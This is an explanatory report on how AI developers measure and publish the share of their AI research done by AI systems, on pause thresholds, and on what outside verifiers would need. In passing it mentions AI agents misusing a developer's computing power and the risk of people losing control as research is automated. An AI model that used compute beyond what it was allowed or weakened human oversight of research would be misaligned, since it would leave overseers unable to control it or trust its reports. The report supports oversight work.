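# Verifying developers' reports of how much AI research is done by AI

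## What is the AI share of AI research, and why does it need checking?

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from choosing experiments to training a new model. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now use their own AI systems for much of this work, and some publish figures for how much. The AI share is the fraction of a developer's AI research and development attributable to AI systems under a stated definition. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put its share at 26% for August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. The figure covers work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision.

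*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work of AI research between two kinds of job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI systems seemed to help most with the engineering. One participant from an AI developer had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

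The AI share of this work depends on what is counted. Suppose a researcher has an idea, an AI system writes the code and runs the experiment, and the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next. The AI system did nearly all of the work if we count lines of code, but very little if we count decisions. Anthropic's own figures differ widely, as Chan and colleagues show by comparing the 26% with the AI share of approved code, which had passed 80% by May 2026.

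The AI share also differs from the speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is than in a baseline period. A developer can have a high share but a modest speed-up if the remaining human tasks, a shortage of computing power or long training runs slow the whole process.

### Why a rising share matters

A rising AI share of AI research is a concern because it could create a feedback loop. As AI systems take on more of the research, a developer in effect gains a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. If the loop ran fast enough, years of progress might fit into months or less. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, call this an intelligence explosion. Earlier technologies had such loops too (better chips run better chip-design software), but they argue that AI may differ in how much of the work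 of building its next generation it could take over.

Whether the loop would accelerate or fade depends largely on the "returns to research effort", written *r*. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so if *r* is below 1, progress fades even with a fully automated research staff. At exactly 1, progress keeps a steady pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and they calculate that at such values the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes full automation and no other bottleneck, and they acknowledge that it rests on limited data and stylised models. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more whoever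 designs it. A share of 26% is far from the full automation that the calculation assumes, so whether the share is rising matters more than its current level.

Two other harms grow with the degree of automation, even without an explosion. Toner and colleagues expect that people will understand and control less of the research as AI systems do more of it, and that faster progress will leave everyone less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond.

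People still disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are. Workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other an early plateau. Toner and colleagues note that better data may not settle the dispute, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and each may be able to interpret the same new data as consistent with its own view. They still want the data, since outsiders now depend almost entirely on the patchy information that companies choose to release.

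### Pause thresholds

A pause threshold is a value of a measured quantity at which a developer would have to slow or stop development. For the AI share, developers might agree on a definition, measure it every few months, and stop expanding automated research once the share reaches, say, 50%. The share ought to rise before the feedback loop takes hold, so the pause would come while people still understand the work. One argument for setting the threshold low is that a rogue developer who ignored a late pause would need less time to reach dangerous capabilities. Each new model speeds up work on its successor, as *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, so the last stretch should go faster than the one before it.

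No adopted law or company policy uses a share of labour as a trigger. The more developed proposals also base their triggers on related quantities rather than on that share.

The nearest is a research note by Davidson (2025), *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson's danger point is AI that could triple a developer's pace of software progress, meaning progress from better algorithms, data and methods without extra hardware. He proposes two warning signs so that a developer can act before reaching that point. The first is that the pace doubles, plausibly because of AI, so that the developer makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 rate, within 18 months. For a developer that used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year, this would mean an eightfold reduction in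 18 months. The second is that AI can perform enough research tasks on its own that a tripling might soon follow. This covers the case where progress accelerates too suddenly for the first sign to appear in time. If either sign appears, Davidson argues, the developer should pause unless it has protective measures in place, including security that can withstand a state's hackers and an outside body that signs off on high-stakes decisions.

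Davidson also thinks that a tripling of speed would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of research tasks. A rough calculation shows why the share has to be so high. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take a quarter of the time, so the speed-up would be at most fourfold. The same calculation for 26% gives a speed-up of about 1.35 times. This is only a guide, because real research is harder to divide into separate parts and AI systems also do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. But it suggests that a threshold on AI's share of research and a threshold on the speed-up could be crossed at quite different times.

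*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring labour. Its first threshold is the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A developer has crossed it when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. This definition avoids counting lines of code, but nobody can observe either loss unless it happens. Clymer and colleagues did not intend the threshold to force a pause. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and attach safety recommendations to them, such as tools to detect AI agents that misuse a developer's computing power.

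Other proposals move further from the share:

- *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, another LessWrong post, would halt development when the "time horizon" of a model passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the measure. The difficulty is range: as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026, METR placed a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.
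- MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, would have technical benchmarks and a panel of experts decide when an intelligence explosion is beginning. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and convene an international convention.
- Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research, and other developers would pause related work.
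- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing power.

The limit on computing power is appealing because hardware is hard to hide. Davidson notes that developers can observe roughly how much hardware their rivals own. But he adds that very rapid software progress would undermine this check, since a developer could then race ahead on the hardware it already has. This is the main reason to examine the research process itself.

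Support for pausing has meanwhile grown inside the industry, but without a numerical threshold for when to pause. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan reports that more than 1,300 employees of US developers signed an open letter asking the government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The statement, quoted in Tastan Sevinc (2026), *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI development*, does not specify a trigger. If a developer will pause only alongside its rivals, they all need to be able to trust one another's figures.

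### Thresholds in company policies

The large developers have safety frameworks, which are written policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. The three best-known frameworks all treat AI research as a risk area, but none measures that risk by the share of the research done by AI.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for AI able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the policy's pledge to pause development when adequate safeguards are missing. The company still reports on research automation, and in those reports it discusses speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a large majority of the company's merged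 code and that AI made its research significantly faster, though it believed not yet twice as fast. AI's share was therefore high on one definition, the share of merged code, while the speed-up was moderate.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The LessWrong post that proposes the two-month horizon objects that these thresholds are too permissive, that nobody can measure the indicators, and that the framework gives OpenAI a way out of its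 requirements. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that the 2025 text lets OpenAI relax those requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. In a passage that Clymer and colleagues quote, the framework describes the risk as the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

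A safety framework's promise to pause can be hard to apply. The coding-AI company Magic committed to "delaying or pausing development in the worst case" until it had contained a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this commitment little credit because Magic set no explicit threshold for the pause and did not say what would count as sufficient containment.

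### Three questions for a verifier

If developers adopted a threshold on the AI share, an outsider confirming that a company was still below it would need to know whether the definition is fixed, the measurement is accurate and the report is honest.

The AI share can change depending on how AI research is defined. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves capabilities, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. Suppose a developer's AI systems lead 300 of its 1,000 capabilities tasks and 50 of its 500 safety tasks. Its AI share is 30% under the narrower definition and about 23% under the broader one. With a threshold at 25%, the choice between two reasonable definitions would decide whether the company has to stop. Reclassification is a change in how a developer labels or counts work that changes the share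 while the work stays the same. A verifier has to be able to rule it out from one report to the next.

Even under a fixed definition, a reported share can be inaccurate. Someone has to judge how much of the work done by people and AI together was the AI system's, and a sincere judge can get this wrong. Tests of what a model can do in isolation don't settle the question, because they may not match how people use the model in practice. In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues recommend using several indicators together, including how researchers spend their time and how research spending divides between people and computing, because no single indicator tracks automation perfectly.

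A developer might also measure its share carefully but publish a different number, or publish only the most convenient of several. Outsiders have little to check the published number against, because almost all the evidence is inside the company and, according to Chan, Winter and their co-authors, existing reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standardised reports to public authorities and third-party auditors, and perhaps placing independent auditors inside some of the companies.

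## What counts as research done by AI?

Before a developer could file a standardised report, someone would have to decide how to calculate the share of research done by AI. They would have to choose a unit of work, such as a task, an hour or a line of code, and decide how to weight each unit. They would also have to decide how much human help an AI system can receive and still get credit for the work, whether abandoned work counts, and which of the company's activities to include in the total.

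### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually split jobs into tasks, because technology tends to take over parts of a job and leave the rest. This can greatly change estimates of how many jobs are at risk. A literature review by the research organisation Epoch AI describes two well-known estimates. Frey and Osborne (2013) asked AI researchers whether machines could take over whole occupations, and concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk. Arntz and colleagues (2016) reworked those scores by task and got 9% across the OECD countries. The two estimates cover different countries, but other task-based studies also found much lower risk than Frey and Osborne did.

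The standard list of tasks for the US economy is O\*NET, a government database that covers about 1,000 occupations, but it is too coarse for AI research. The first task in its closest entry, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, June 2026) proposes a finer list for AI research alone. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled its more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. The list appeared in an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their writers' views, not necessarily the organisation's.

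The tasks fall into six phases of the research cycle, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The Run phase, for example, might begin with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. It covers watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters healthy and the systems that serve models to users stable. The authors split a task further wherever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They considered arranging the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

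Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far the authors think current AI automates it. These ratings are the automation levels:

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | "AI adds nothing" | All of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | "Occasionally convenient" for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | "Meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task" | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
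| 3 | Collaborates | "Large chunks under close human direction" | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, "end to end from a high-level ask" | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task, end to end | "Little or no" involvement |

The authors describe the ratings as "quite subjective" and suggest that internal benchmarks might eventually do better. They expect to have missed some tasks and misdescribed others. They also doubt that the ratings can easily be turned into a single trend line, because that would require knowing which tasks AI has to take over before an intelligence explosion begins. Their more basic worry, raised in a footnote, is that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human research, in which case a list of human tasks "would completely miss the action".

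The list rates kinds of task, such as catching a failing training run. A company does each kind many times a month, with more AI help some times than others. To get an AI share from the scale, a person or an AI model has to rate individual pieces of work, and someone then has to combine the ratings.

### An invented month

The following example is invented, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to check. In one month a developer completes 100 pieces of work:

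- 70 coding tasks, each of which would take a skilled person 2 hours. AI leads 60 and collaborates on 10.
- 20 experiments, each of which would take 8 hours. AI leads 5 and collaborates on 15.
- 10 design decisions, such as which training method to scale up, each of which takes 20 hours. AI only assists.

That makes 500 hours of work, of which 140 are coding, 160 are experiments and 200 are design decisions. Here are five ways to calculate the AI share:

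| What counts as AI's work | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at level 3 or above | 90 of 100 tasks | 90% |
| Tasks at level 4 | 65 of 100 tasks | 65% |
| Hours at level 3 or above | 300 of 500 hours | 60% |
| Hours at level 4 | 160 of 500 hours | 32% |
| Hours at level 4, with decision hours weighing double | 160 of 700 weighted hours | 23% |

With a pause threshold of 50%, the company would have to stop under three of these five rules, even though the work and the raters' judgements are the same in every row.

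### Units and weights

In this example, counting tasks gives AI a higher share than counting hours because AI leads mostly short tasks. The pattern is probably the same at real developers. In a report from its Economic Index, a project that tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

A count of tasks also depends on how finely the work is divided. If the developer recorded each design decision as five steps of 4 hours, there would be 140 tasks instead of 100, and the share at level 4 would fall from 65% to 46%, while the share by hours would stay at 32%. Epoch AI's list has this problem too. It divides tasks that call for research "taste" especially finely, because people disagree about how well AI handles them. That makes sense for following the debate, but simply counting the automated tasks on the list would give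 extra weight to taste.

Measuring work in hours solves the problem of division, but there are two kinds of hours to count. The example uses the time a skilled person would have needed, which someone has to estimate. The time people actually spend is easier to record, but it shrinks as AI takes over, so an AI share calculated from timesheets could fall as automation increased. If supervising an AI-led task takes a tenth of the time that doing it would, the 160 hours of AI-led work become 16 while the other 340 stay the same, and AI-led work makes up less than 5% of the recorded hours.

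Lines of code are easier to count than either, but they can overstate AI's contribution. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because people can now easily generate large amounts of very low-value code. This is an informed guess, not a measurement, but it fits the fact that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts to limit overall progress. Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, are an even worse unit. A person thinking at a whiteboard produces none, and a model can use more of them on the same problem without doing more research.

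Decisions are closer to what people worry about, since a single choice about what to train can direct months of engineering. In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues propose surveying how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions about research priorities, training runs and deployment. But these decisions are few and varied, so the percentage made by AI would be unstable. It is also hard to say who decided when a person approves an AI system's recommendation after a quick look.

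Any unit can be weighted by importance. Doubling the weight of decision hours lowers the share at level 4 from 32% to 23% and the share at level 3 or above from 60% to 43%, which would bring the company back under the threshold. Anthropic's Economic Index report also used weights when it estimated how much of each occupation Claude could perform. It weighted tasks by their importance within the job and by Claude's success rate, which changed the estimates of jobs' exposure to AI.

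For a threshold meant to detect a feedback loop, tasks would ideally be weighted by how much each one holds back the research as a whole. Timesheets don't show this, and it changes as AI removes bottlenecks. Weighting tasks by hours worked is cruder, but two people with the same records are more likely to agree on the result.

### How much help still leaves AI the credit?

In the invented month, moving the cut-off from level 3 to level 4 lowers the share, measured in hours, from 60% to 32%. The gap can be wider in practice. Anthropic's share at level 4 is 26%, while Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

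Either cut-off misstates AI's share of the work. At level 3 a person still makes the decisions and assembles the result, so a cut-off there gives AI full credit for joint work. A cut-off at level 4 gives AI no credit for the large chunks it did at level 3, but full credit for tasks that a person supervised and corrected. It also makes the share change abruptly. If AI went from collaborating to leading on the 15 remaining experiments, the share by hours would rise from 32% to 56%, although AI had already been doing much of that work.

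Partial credit would smooth this out. If the developer divided each rating by five and averaged the results over all hours, the invented month would have an AI share of 58%. But that calculation assumes that the step from "assists" to "collaborates" is the same size as the step from "collaborates" to "leads", and the scale only puts the levels in order. Publishing the hours at each level would avoid this assumption, though a pause threshold would still need a rule for combining them.

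The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is blurry. An engineer might give an AI system a one-sentence instruction and then correct the system six times. The instruction is a high-level request and level 4 allows for corrections, but six of them begin to look like close direction. People often correct AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. A rule that ignored follow-ups would therefore miss a good deal of human work, especially where the science was hardest. These were academics using a chat assistant, so the proportion inside a developer could be quite different.

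Liao and colleagues also looked at where ideas came from. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked the AI system to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the system to refine or evaluate it. Anyone who gives credit only for carrying out the work might give an AI system none for suggesting a successful experiment that a person ran, and would give it full credit for running an experiment that a person suggested.

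Other classifications differ in what they count as done by AI. Poleg's *AI at Work* charts how much workplace use of Claude is automation, using data from Anthropic's Economic Index. The chart counts as automation both "directive" use, where a person hands over a task, and "feedback loop" use, where a person keeps passing back results such as error messages until the task is done. A rater using Epoch AI's scale might place feedback loop use at level 3 or level 4. An "automation share" from one classification is therefore not comparable with an AI share from another.

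Written definitions leave room for raters, including AI models, to disagree. Economists at Northwestern University and American University asked three AI models how exposed various occupations were to AI. According to Investor.bg's *AI спори сам със себе си за бъдещето на професиите*, a Bulgarian summary of a Wall Street Journal story, even the two models that agreed most often differed in about a quarter of cases. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. Judging the future of an occupation is harder than judging a finished piece of work, so this result is a poor guide to how often raters would disagree over a developer's records. Still, the disagreement is a reason to have several raters judge the same sample and to publish how often they agree.

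### Failed and discarded work

Much research fails, and a failed experiment can still be useful if it rules something out. When people do the research, their failures count as part of the work. It is harder to decide whether to count an AI system's failures, because it can produce many of them with little effort. An agent might try forty versions of a training method overnight, and a researcher might keep only one.

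Suppose that in the invented month people throw away the output of 20 of the 60 coding tasks that AI led. If those 20 tasks still count as done by AI, the share by number of tasks at level 4 stays at 65%. If the developer counts only work that it kept, the share is 45 of 80 tasks, or 56%. If the 20 stay in the total as work that AI failed to do, the share is 45%, which is under the threshold.

A developer can count all the work AI attempts or only the work that is kept. Counting attempts measures how much AI does, which is useful to people who supervise it. Counting kept work is closer to measuring AI's contribution to progress, but it leaves out informative failures and depends on when the developer checks, since a team may discard code months after accepting it. The developer also has to apply the same rule to people. Counting every human dead end but only AI's successes would lower the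 AI share, and the reverse would raise it.

### What goes into the total?

The total, or denominator, is all the work the developer compares AI's part with. Including safety research changes this total, as the previous section's example showed, and so does including operations. Epoch AI's list includes maintaining the systems that serve models to users. This work does not usually make any model more capable, so a strict definition of AI research would exclude much of it. If AI were good at this maintenance, including it would raise the AI share of "research" without any change in the research itself.

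Even if a developer keeps the same definition of what counts, the total amount of work will still change, because automation changes what work people and machines do. A comment on the Redwood Research blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason.

The most obvious change is that automated work becomes easier to do, so the developer does more of it. Suppose the developer does three times as much coding in the month after the invented one. AI now leads 180 of 210 coding tasks and collaborates on the other 30, the same proportions as before. The experiments and design decisions stay the same. The share by hours at level 4 rises from 32% to 51%, because 400 of 780 hours are now AI-led. The company has crossed the threshold although AI is no better at any kind of task than a month earlier. Some of this increase is real if the extra code is valuable,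 but almost none of it is if the code consists of minor tools that nobody would have paid a person to write.

AI also creates new tasks, many of which involve checking its output. Chan and colleagues expect that human involvement may shift towards verifying that AI systems designed and ran experiments correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Something similar seems to be happening in science more widely. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output.

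New human work lowers AI's share even when AI does as much as before. If people also did 20 reviews of 5 hours each in the invented month, the share by hours at level 4 would be 160 of 600, or 27%. A falling share could therefore mean that people were supervising AI more carefully.

Old tasks can disappear as well. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that summarises the main findings of an experiment. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems may pass information to one another in other ways. It would be more serious if design decisions disappeared. Researchers choose experiments carefully because they can't run them all. If AI made it possible to try every option, there would be less left to decide. Without its ten design decisions, the invented month has 300 hours of work and an AI share of 53% at level 4, even before counting the additional experiments.

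### A fixed list or an updated one?

One response is to fix the list of tasks and the weight of each kind of work. In the invented month, coding accounts for 28% of the hours, experiments for 32% and design decisions for 40%. If the developer keeps those weights, tripling the coding leaves the AI share at 32%, because AI leads the same proportion of each kind of work as before. A fixed list also keeps the meaning of a pause threshold the same from one report to the next. The Redwood Research comment is therefore a much weaker objection to a fixed list than to a share of whatever work the company is doing at the time.

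A fixed list can misstate AI's share of research when some tasks are no longer needed. If experiments became so cheap that nobody had to choose between them, design decisions would still carry 40% of the weight with a rating of "assists". The AI share would stay at 32% even though AI led more than half of the remaining work. The list would also leave out the new work of checking AI output, which may be where people still have the most control. The footnote to Epoch AI's list describes this problem, which becomes more likely as automation changes research. Epoch AI's authors expect to add tasks, clarify descriptions and rate the list again as AI improves.

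A pause threshold would probably work better with a fixed list that is revised on dates set in advance. Statisticians measure consumer prices in a similar way, by tracking the cost of a set basket of goods and changing the basket from time to time. When a developer moves to a new list, it could rate at least one month of work under both versions and publish both results. If the old list gave 32% and the new one 53%, everyone would know that the revision caused the jump. The parties would then have to negotiate what the 50% threshold should become on the new list, since a rater can't settle that.

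Between revisions of the list, the developer could also report the percentage of work hours that fit no task on it. If that figure grew from 5% to 30%, the list would be going out of date and the reported AI share would be less trustworthy. The figure would still omit any new way of improving models that raters didn't recognise as research.

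## How did developers arrive at the shares they have published?

Anthropic has published two main figures for Claude's part in its work. It calculated the AI share of 26% by having Claude rate tasks collected from the company's own records. It calculated the share of code that Claude writes by tracing lines of code to their author. OpenAI has sorted its agents' activity by type of work but has not given a single AI share.

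### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, but Anthropic drew the tasks from its own work.

A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes Anthropic's method. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

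For August, the result was 26% of the work at level 4 and none at level 5. The figure of more than 90% at level 3 or above includes that 26%, so roughly 64% was at level 3. This overlap is easy to miss in press reports. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of it, as if these were separate amounts.

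Much of the work that counted in August may already have been at level 3 in February, just below the cut-off at level 4. The rise from under 1% in February therefore doesn't mean that Claude was doing 26 times as much research by August.

The comparison also depends on which tasks the rater looked at. The sample came from July, and IT之家 does not explain how Anthropic rated February's work. If Claude looked up how people did the same kinds of task in February, the index works like the fixed list described in the previous section, and a change in the mix of work can't have caused the rise. But the index would omit anything people did in February that they had stopped doing by July. If Anthropic drew a fresh sample for February, some of the rise could reflect a change in what the company was working on.

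### From ratings to a percentage

Anthropic had to decide how much each rating should count in order to turn its ratings into a percentage of "the work". IT之家's summary doesn't include the weights, and the meaning of the 26% depends on them. If every sampled task counts equally, Claude led about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks. If every fine category counts equally, Claude led about 98 of the 378 categories, and a category with ten tasks counts as much as one with a hundred.

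These two choices could give very different shares. If the 98 categories Claude led were common chores that together contained half of the sampled tasks, the AI share would be 26% by category and 50% by task. An outsider would therefore need the weights as well as the ratings to recalculate the index.

Consistent mistakes by the rater are a more serious worry than the size of the sample, because adding more tasks would not reduce them. With 15,000 tasks chosen at random and counted equally, a 95% margin of error around 26% would be less than one percentage point either way.

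The share is sensitive to mistakes at the line between levels 3 and 4 because so much of the work is at level 3. Suppose the true figures are 26% at level 4 and 64% at level 3. Wrongly rating one in ten of the level 3 pieces as level 4 would add more than six points to the share, while wrongly rating one in ten of the level 4 pieces as level 3 would subtract less than three. A rater that made both mistakes at that rate would therefore report about 30%, overstating the share even though it was equally likely to err in either direction on a given piece.

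Having one Claude model investigate and another rate the findings is better than having a single model grade its own. But the two models may share blind spots, and the rater depends on what the investigator finds. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Anthropic also calls the index a prototype and concedes that developers have no standard method that would let outsiders compare companies. It suggests that other developers could regularly publish similar measurements. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. The AI share depends on how a company chooses to work as well as on what its models can do.

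### Who has checked the index?

The 26% is Anthropic's own figure until outside evaluators report. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It says the evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including those it published in September.

METR, an outside group, has since examined the related question of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the main finding was that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this review was separate from the planned evaluators'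 work and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its speed.

METR's finding is about speed, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%. The earlier rough calculation gave a speed-up of only about 1.35 times for a 26% share, on the assumption that people did the rest at their old pace. If AI also made people 1.5 times as fast at the remaining 74%, research would go about twice as fast. A share of 10% or 40% could also fit a doubling, with a different assumption about the rest of the work.

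### Shares of code

Measuring the share of code written by AI requires a rule for deciding who wrote each line, but not a judgement about who led a task. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase as of May. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write, edit and run code itself.

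According to a footnote, Anthropic measures the share of lines merged to production, meaning the code that the company runs, that it can attribute to Claude. It considers this share conservative because its attribution system misses some of what Claude wrote. The lines that it does not attribute to Claude also include some that no person wrote, such as code that ordinary software generates automatically.

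These details can change the reported share substantially even when the way people work stays the same. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code and attributes 800 of them to Claude. Of the other 200, 100 are auto-generated. Claude's share of all the lines is 80%. If the company leaves out the auto-generated lines, the share is 800 of 900, or 89%. If Claude also wrote 40 of the remaining 100 lines and the attribution system missed them, the corrected share is 840 of 900, or 93%.

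The same footnote mentions a higher public estimate from Anthropic's leaders, that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure is a measurement of production code. Some of the press put the higher number in the headline, including The Decoder, which reported that Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. A reader who saw 80% in one article and 90% in a later one could mistake the difference for growth.

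Experimental code may be closer to research than production code is, since researchers write much of it to test ideas and then throw it away. A 2025 discussion on Redwood Research's blog about AI writing 90% of code used another criterion, "what gets committed to relevant repositories". Repositories are where programmers keep shared code, and someone has to decide which ones are relevant.

Google reported a figure of 75% for its own code in April 2026. That is five points below Anthropic's 80%, but leaving out auto-generated lines added nine points in the example above, so the gap can't show which company has automated more. Google also makes a lot of software unrelated to AI research, so a figure for the whole company would mostly describe how its engineers build other products.

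Anthropic's code share also includes code that isn't for research. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the company's API, the interface through which customers' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the service more reliable but did not make a model more capable. Anthropic offers them as an example of work that would not have happened without AI.

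Much of Claude's code seems to be extra in this sense. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640. Claude can have replaced at most 100 of the engineer's lines, so at least 540 of the lines it writes are extra.

So the share of code could pass 80% mainly because the total grew. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

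### OpenAI's breakdown of agent work

OpenAI published its own account of research automation on 6 September 2026. It sorted the tokens its AI agents used by research task, following a list from Epoch AI, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. People had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

None of this gives an AI share, because a breakdown of tokens covers only the agents' work. If agents spend 60% of their tokens on writing code, they could be doing nearly all of the company's coding or only a third of it. To calculate a share, OpenAI would also have to measure people's work, in a unit that applies to both agents and people.

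The breakdown can still show what agents use their tokens for and whether that changes. If the share they use to choose experiments rose from 5% to 20%, that would be a reason to check who makes those choices, but it would not prove that agents had taken them over. The agents might be using more words to say the same thing, or researchers might have started asking them for more suggestions.

The intervention rate is closer to what the automation levels are meant to measure, but it doesn't translate into them either. A task in which a person once approved an expensive run counts the same as one that people had to rescue twenty times. The rate also covers only successful tasks, so it omits those that failed even after people stepped in.

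### What counts as success?

Anthropic also used an AI judge to measure success, but with a stricter definition. Claude reviewed Claude Code sessions and counted a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted "without requiring corrections". On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic notes that changes in the kind of work people bring to Claude can make these rates swing in the short term.

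Under this definition, many of OpenAI's successes might not count. Suppose a company's agents complete 60 of 100 long tasks, and people correct them along the way in 35 of those 60. The success rate is 60% if corrected work counts and 25% if it doesn't. Not every intervention is a correction, so the real difference could be smaller, but the two companies' success rates still measure different things.

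Anthropic also had Claude judge research decisions, which is harder. In sessions from January to March 2026, the company found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%.

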